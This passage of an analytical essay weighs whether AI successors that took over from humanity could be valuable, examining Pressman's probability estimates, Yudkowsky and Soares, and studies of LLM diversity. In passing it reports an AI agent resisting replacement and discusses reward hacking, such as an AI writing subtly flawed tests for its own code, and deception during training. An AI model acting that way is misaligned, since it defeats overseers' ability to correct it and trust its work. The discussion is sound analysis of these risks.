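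The step from complexity to value needs its own argument. lumpenspace says that the growth of intelligence, agency and understanding is the only process we know of that can generate new value. On that view, intelligence is good because of what it produces, and a universe where it produced only better weapons would have little value. Human history gives this view limited support, since human intelligence did produce mathematics and music, but in animals that could already feel pleasure and care about each other. A commenter complained that lumpenspace seems to like more intelligence regardless of its goals, and hasn't argued for this.

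### Handing power to a mind that doesn't value variety

Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would someday compete for resources and that the best would win. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the New York Times account of this conversation in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. Someone who looks forward to many kinds of intelligence should worry about what happens after the best one wins.

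Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a version of the paradox of tolerance. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a society that tolerates everyone, including people determined to end tolerance, will eventually lose it. They argue that most possible minds don't care whether other kinds of mind flourish. A superintelligence of this sort would want resources, and would use its head start to prevent any other civilisation from arising in its part of the universe. So a person who loves diversity can't consistently hand it control, even though its own values would add to the world's diversity.

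This argument works well against anyone who welcomes every successor out of open-mindedness. It doesn't work against Land, as lumpenspace presents him, because he values the growth of intelligence and could accept one mind that absorbed all the others. Effective accelerationists should take it more seriously, since a mind without rivals would end the competition they rely on. They can reply, as lumpenspace does about singletons, that such a mind would stagnate and lose its position, but that might take billions of years.

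Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, opposes centralised control based on fear and wants "decentralized cooperation" instead. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* explains that he means people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. This would preserve variety. But he also predicts that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power, and he gives no reason why they would keep cooperating once they no longer needed help.

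Successors that do value variety escape the paradox, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to them in principle. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, and they hope for a future shared with strange new civilisations, but they object to building it before anyone knows how to choose its values. If Faggella wants people to wait until they can recognise a worthy successor, he disagrees with them only about how to recognise one and how long that will take.

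Valuing variety is also not enough to make a successor worthy. It might count a slightly different shade of pixel in every galaxy as variety. It might value variety in minds without caring about their welfare, and create a new form of misery because no galaxy yet contained it. Even a kind and discerning successor could not treat all values alike, because it would have to restrain civilisations that wanted to take everything for themselves.

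Mistakes of this sort would be hard to correct. A commenter on *A case against successionism for Galaxy Brain Gavin* considers an AI that governs humans but keeps them alive to help it when it gets stuck. The commenter argues that if the AI's values are the problem, it may not want the solution, so the humans could help only if they were still in charge. The commenter cites Anthropic's experiments in which an AI agent resisted replacement even by a more capable model with the same goals.

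Permanent human control carries a similar risk, because humans may be wrong about what is good. Forethought has published an argument for eventually handing decisions to AIs willing to revise their values through careful philosophy. According to this argument, a world locked into something close to current human values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. On this view, intelligence matters because an intelligent AI may discover what is worth wanting, so greater intelligence would be no improvement in an AI that had stopped questioning its values.

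## Pressman's estimate that AI successors would be worth having

Competition between AIs is one reason to expect an AI's universe to contain minds worth having. Another is that present methods of building AI may already lead towards such minds. John David Pressman, who has trained agents based on language models, makes the second argument in *Varieties of Doom* (2025) and gives numerical estimates.

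Pressman thinks that a universe colonised by minds somewhat like ours might be worth 70% as much as one colonised by humans, and far more than one full of paperclips. He still says that deliberately causing an AI takeover would be an atrocity. To show why the kind of successor matters, he imagines choosing between two buttons. The first pauses AI development for thirty years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that leaves humanity unable ever to industrialise again. The second builds AI, with a 10% chance that a successor species kills everyone and spreads through the galaxies. Pressman would press the second button if the successors were recognisable minds, and the first if they made paperclips.

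His own figures don't quite support that rule. If the best human future is worth 1 and a ruined Earth is worth almost nothing, the first button is worth 0.85. The second is worth 0.90 even if the AI makes only paperclips, and 0.97 if the successors are worth 0.70. Someone who maximized expected value would press the second button either way. At a 30% chance of takeover, though, the second button would be worth 0.70 with paperclips and 0.91 with successors, so the choice would depend on which kind of AI people were likely to build.

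### Why a working agent might be bored and curious

Yudkowsky told Faggella in an interview that a valuable future would contain "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman accepts this standard and considers each part in turn. He makes "fun" more specific with a list from *Value is Fragile*, asking whether AIs would get bored, keep learning, feel that they choose freely, and avoid wireheading (tampering with one's own reward instead of earning it).

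Pressman thinks boredom is closer to a general mechanism that any mind based on prediction needs than to one human taste among many, like a taste for fat. A language model chooses each word based on the words so far, so repeating a word makes further repetition more likely. Suppose the odds of repeating start at 1 to 9 and triple with each repetition. The chance of another repeat then goes from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and soon the model produces nothing else. If a rule also divided the odds by four at each repetition, they would shrink by a quarter each time, which would break the loop.

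Pressman sees boredom as a way to prevent loops over many timescales. He also suggests it may be a drive to explore more when learning slows too much. He expects any working agent to have some version of it, but puts his estimate at 90% to allow for versions we wouldn't value.

Pressman makes a similar argument about active learning, in which an agent chooses what to work on next, ideally something just beyond its present ability. He points out that humans do this, as do several successful AI systems, including Voyager, an NVIDIA agent that plays Minecraft. He therefore expects any successful design to include it, and again puts the probability at 90%.

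These are good reasons to expect agents that don't get stuck, but weaker reasons to expect variety in what they build. A loop in an AI's thinking prevents it from reaching its goals, while making titanium cubes for a billion years may be its goal. Active learning wouldn't prevent the cube-making either, as the cheesecake AI shows. The boredom Yudkowsky cares about is a more specific habit than not getting stuck on a word.

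Pressman could answer that boredom affects what an agent values as well as how it thinks, since he classes it as "terminal reward machinery". That seems plausible if the mechanism operates while an agent's goals are forming, but less so if developers add it afterwards as a rule about which words the finished model may repeat.

### Six numbers multiplied

Pressman gives a probability for each trait.

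| Trait | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs are conscious | 0.8 | Language models may have an inner life |
| More than one of them exists | 0.9 | Interstellar distances would split even a single mind |
| They care about each other | 0.99 | Minds that want fun would want to have it together |
| They get bored | 0.9 | Agents need protection from loops |
| They don't hack their own reward | 0.8 | An agent that cheats itself can't carry out long plans |
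| They learn actively | 0.9 | Successful agents already do |

The product is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46.

Pressman calls the product, 0.46, basically a coin flip, then lowers it to about a third because his list is incomplete. He also gives AIs a 0.5 chance of having a subjective experience of will, which would reduce the product to 0.23 if he included it. He leaves it out because he doesn't think a valuable life needs a feeling of free choice, so long as it doesn't involve feeling trapped.

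Finally, Pressman multiplies the chances that each of the six traits is *absent* and gets 0.0000004. This is his estimate of the probability of the classic paperclip scenario, where nothing of value survives. He admits that it seems a little extreme and says he has previously put the figure below 1%.

Pressman gives his most elaborate argument for the figure on reward hacking. An AI that plans far ahead to maximise its reward will probably find that taking control of the reward counter is easier than doing the work. People could do something similar with heroin, but most have learned to fear it. Pressman hopes that agents can learn the same lesson from tasks whose success is easy to verify, where cheating on one step ruins the whole plan. He thinks nobody will have a generally capable agent until someone solves this problem, so any such agents probably won't hack their rewards.

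One commenter asked whether developers might patch one hack after another until an AI was sophisticated enough to hide what it was doing. Pressman replied that no such patch would stop an AI from writing subtly flawed tests for its own code, and that checking every test by hand would cancel the benefit of automation. The commenter then suggested less laborious precautions, such as having different copies of an AI write the code and its tests, and planting errors to see whether the tests catch them. Companies divide up work for similar reasons. If precautions like these are good enough for business, useful agents could arrive long before anyone has taught an AI not to cheat, and 0.8 is too high.

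### What the product measures

Another commenter asked whether multiplying requires the traits to be independent. It doesn't if each figure is the chance of one trait given all the traits before it. Pressman's 0.99 for caring seems to be of this kind, since it assumes that others exist to care about. But he estimates most of the traits separately, and they are unlikely to be independent because the same training would produce all of them. If the six figures are separate chances, the chances of failure add up to 71%, so the probability of having every trait could be anywhere from 29%, if no two failures happen together, to 80%, if they coincide as much as possible.

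The figure for paperclips depends even more on independence. An AI with no others around it certainly doesn't care about others, so, as one commenter noted, the 0.01 in that calculation should be 1, which by itself makes the result a hundred times larger. Pressman's figures, reading the 0.99 as he seems to, are also compatible with a 10% chance that training produces something so alien that it has none of the traits, with any other failures being independent. In that case, the chance that every trait is present rises to 70%, and the chance that every trait is absent rises from one in 2.5 million to one in ten.

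Even a corrected figure wouldn't be the chance of a universe full of paperclips, because a paperclip maximiser could have most or all of the six traits. A commenter on Pressman's post described one that is aware of itself, consists of many cooperating parts, avoids loops, keeps learning and insists on real paperclips. It has five of the traits, and all six if cooperation counts as care. Its universe has some value if it enjoys making paperclips, but enjoyment isn't one of the six traits.

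Pressman intends boredom, learning and the refusal to wirehead to stand in for fun, but they are a poor substitute. A prisoner who is bored, studies law, refuses drugs and worries about his cellmate has all six traits and may still be miserable. A universe full of minds like his would be varied and complex, but it could still be worse than one full of cubes.

Several critics also dispute how the traits combine. If Yudkowsky is right that losing one essential value removes nearly all of a future's worth, the important figure is the chance that at least one trait is missing. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* calculated this from Pressman's numbers as about 0.54. On Yudkowsky's view, a nearly worthless future would therefore be slightly more likely than not. The commenter doesn't accept that view, and thinks that trillions of identical blissful minds would be better than nothing.

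Another commenter thought the 70% was at least ten times too high. Two of the commenter's three examples, an AI that lacks only a desire for novelty and one that lacks only a concern for consciousness, resemble Yudkowsky's. In the third, an AI shares every human value except happiness and creates fascinating people who are constantly miserable. If a future has a one-third chance of happening, lowering its worth from 70% to 7% cuts its expected value from 23% to 2.3%. Lowering all six of Pressman's probabilities by 0.1 would only halve their product. His result therefore depends more on how values combine than on how likely AIs are to get bored.

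### Whether anything would be "amusing or cool"

An AI's universe might fall well short of Pressman's standard and still be interesting. Someone asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that had killed everyone would make something as boring as paperclips. The questioner suggested that neural networks might be inscrutable enough, and distances in space large enough, to produce AIs with a mixture of drives "that we might find amusing or cool in some way". Yudkowsky dismissed this with "That's not how anything works" and expected the boring kind.

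David Udell was puzzled by this confidence and tried to reconstruct the reasons for it in *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*. In his reconstruction, training, like evolution, is a blind search that settles on the first goal that works reasonably well. Evolution favours animals that spread their genes, but reptiles can't have this as a goal because they don't understand what a gene is. They evolved a desire for the sensations of sex instead. Udell adds that the search favours simple goals. A goal that captured most of what humans care about would be complicated, and much simpler ones would do just as well in training, so the search would be extremely unlikely to find such a goal by chance.

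A preference for simplicity is usually modelled by halving a goal's probability for each extra bit in its description. If a goal close to human values takes 100 bits more than the simplest goal that works, it is about 10^30 times less likely. This is a strong argument against any *particular* complicated goal. But each extra bit also doubles the number of possible goals, so complicated goals as a group may not be unlikely at all. The remaining question is what share of them would lead to anything humans find interesting, and the answer depends on how strictly we define "interesting".

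Some replies to Udell suggested that it demands very little. One reader's first reaction to warp drives and Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's light) was that they are cool. Udell agreed that expanding AI empires would be at least slightly cool, but pointed out that the idea of a space empire already reflects a lot of what humans care about. Truly efficient behaviour on that scale might be very dull. Another reader thought that human values could be more generic than they look, and might arise from little more than curiosity and the pursuit of power. Others appealed to evolution, which has no interesting aims but produced us. Many people even want children for their own sake, which is fairly close to what evolution selects for.

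A reader also challenged the premise about simplicity. A goal that appears early in training may influence what the AI learns later, which could help that goal persist. The outcome would then depend on the order of events as well as on how simple each goal is. On this account, an unaligned AI might keep many different inhuman values, which would make its universe more complex but not necessarily more likely to contain something we would value.

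Another reader compared AI training to sending a rover to Mars. Because engineers aim the rover at Mars, a small mistake could well produce a near miss. Udell thought the analogy failed if an AI could deceive its makers, because it might seem on course throughout training and then pursue a completely unrelated goal. The reader answered that this would be more like crashing on the launch pad, and that developers will probably have some way of reducing the risk.

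Pressman offers a better answer to the argument about reptiles. Different neural networks trained on data about the same world tend to learn similar concepts, and researchers can translate between the internal representations of two models without any examples of matching pairs. So a language model may have a good concept of happiness before anyone trains it to pursue a goal, whereas no reptile had a concept of genes. Pressman thinks this changes the problem from impossible in principle to merely tricky. Developers still have to make the right concept into the goal, so he doesn't conclude that alignment will happen by default.

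Commenters pointed out that some of the evidence for shared concepts comes from small models, and that developers now use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Pressman agrees that this kind of training doesn't converge in the same way. He also concedes that even if all AIs describe the universe in the same way, they could want very different things, including paperclips.

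Both sides of the exchange with Udell cared less about complexity itself than the word "interesting" suggests. When a reader asked why interesting things would matter if no humans were left to be interested, Udell explained that the word meant valuable by human standards in at least some respect, and that a happy AI civilisation would be better than paperclips. The reader had assumed a different view after seeing people claim that interesting things are worth having even if nothing sentient takes an interest in them.

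### Whether anyone would be there

In 2022 Soares was much more doubtful than Pressman that an AI would be conscious. He gave a 90% chance that if people made hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. That implies a chance of at most about 11% for any one of these systems (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1), even if all of them are conscious in the other 10% of cases. He argued that consciousness seems to be an accident of our evolutionary history, and that an AI doesn't need it to control the world. As an example, he imagined a time machine that tries random actions and starts again until the universe is full of paperclips. This machine would outwit anyone who got in its way, even though it doesn't think.

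Pressman's and Soares's estimates may differ partly because Pressman is thinking of AIs that descend from models trained on human writing, while Soares was thinking of superintelligences in general. Pressman also expects consciousness to depend on an AI's design. He doubts that tree search, the method chess programs use to look ahead through possible moves, involves any consciousness, so he thinks an AI that relies on it heavily is less likely to be conscious.

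Soares did not treat consciousness as essential to a universe worth having. He guessed that the most common kind of advanced alien might be what he called "unconscious brethren", who feel nothing but turn their galaxies into something cool. He found it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe with such creatures to an empty one. This view is much more favorable to complexity without feeling than his parable of the puppet shows, published a year later. The two cases differ, however, because the aliens would have a history and a culture and could be fascinating to talk to, and Soares thought much of their value might come from their dealings with us. He expected worse from AI because he thought evolution was more likely than AI training to produce values that overlap with ours.

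A commenter on Pressman's post went further than Soares, saying that if language models turned out to feel nothing, it would only prove that "a Disneyland without children would be fine actually". The phrase "Disneyland without children" comes from Bostrom, who used it to describe a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the chance a superintelligence would care about consciousness is significantly below 50%, and that the chance it would care about happy experiences is lower still. They call this a made-up number and say they wouldn't be shocked to be wrong, because pleasure and consciousness may be crude solutions to problems that many minds face.

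An AI's values are a better guide to its universe than whether it is conscious. Even if some deep kind of thinking is naturally conscious, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would need to use most of its matter and energy for it. They add that an AI might remove its own consciousness if it neither valued it nor found it useful. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* raised the same problem for Pressman's estimate of 0.8. The reply was that intelligence requires awareness of one's situation, so an AI couldn't optimise it away. But that would guarantee only as much awareness as the AI needed to run things, and the rest of its universe would contain minds only if the AI wanted them there.

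### What present models do with a free hand

If boredom and curiosity come naturally to AI agents, today's models might already show signs of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how much language models' answers vary when a request has no single right answer. They gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored pairs of answers for similarity. Identical answers score 1, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

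In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly answered that time is a river and, less often, that it is a weaver.

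In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the earlier study did so two or three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. But neither team collected human answers, so it isn't clear whether people's answers would be more varied.

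They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and eleven other topics. Of the 750 answers about time, 80.5% mentioned a river. Other metaphors included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, but much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used a river. For those answers, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of metaphors of only 1.86, where two equally common metaphors would give 2. However, time was one of their least varied topics, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

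These results don't show whether models get bored, because each answer came from a fresh conversation. A model writing its fiftieth river had no memory of the other forty-nine. The studies measure variety between copies of a mind, which a tiled universe lacks, and current models seem to have rather little of it by default. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could prompt itself to be more varied if it wanted variety.

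The resemblance between different models fits Pressman's view that AIs trained on similar data aren't random draws from a vast range of possible minds. But it also complicates his estimate, because he counts on AIs having others to have fun with, and if those others are nearly the same, having many of them may add little. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that combining several models may not produce true diversity.

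Boredom is easier to look for in agents that remember what they have done, like those in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). The experiment ran models including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and o3 without giving them a task. Each time an agent finished a response, the program called it again with its full history and a private note it had written to itself. Agents could also save lasting memories and send messages to the operator. The paper's subtitle refers to "spontaneous meta-cognitive patterns", meaning that agents thought about their own thinking without being asked.

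Curiosity in these agents would be harder to call spontaneous. The prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored may just have been following instructions. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was also set to 0.2 or lower, and low settings tend to make repeated runs of one model more alike. A better test of curiosity would leave exploration out of the prompt, run the agents for much longer, and check whether they kept finding new subjects after learning all they could from the old ones. Unlike the cheesecake AI, even an agent that passed this test would have had no goal of its own to finish.
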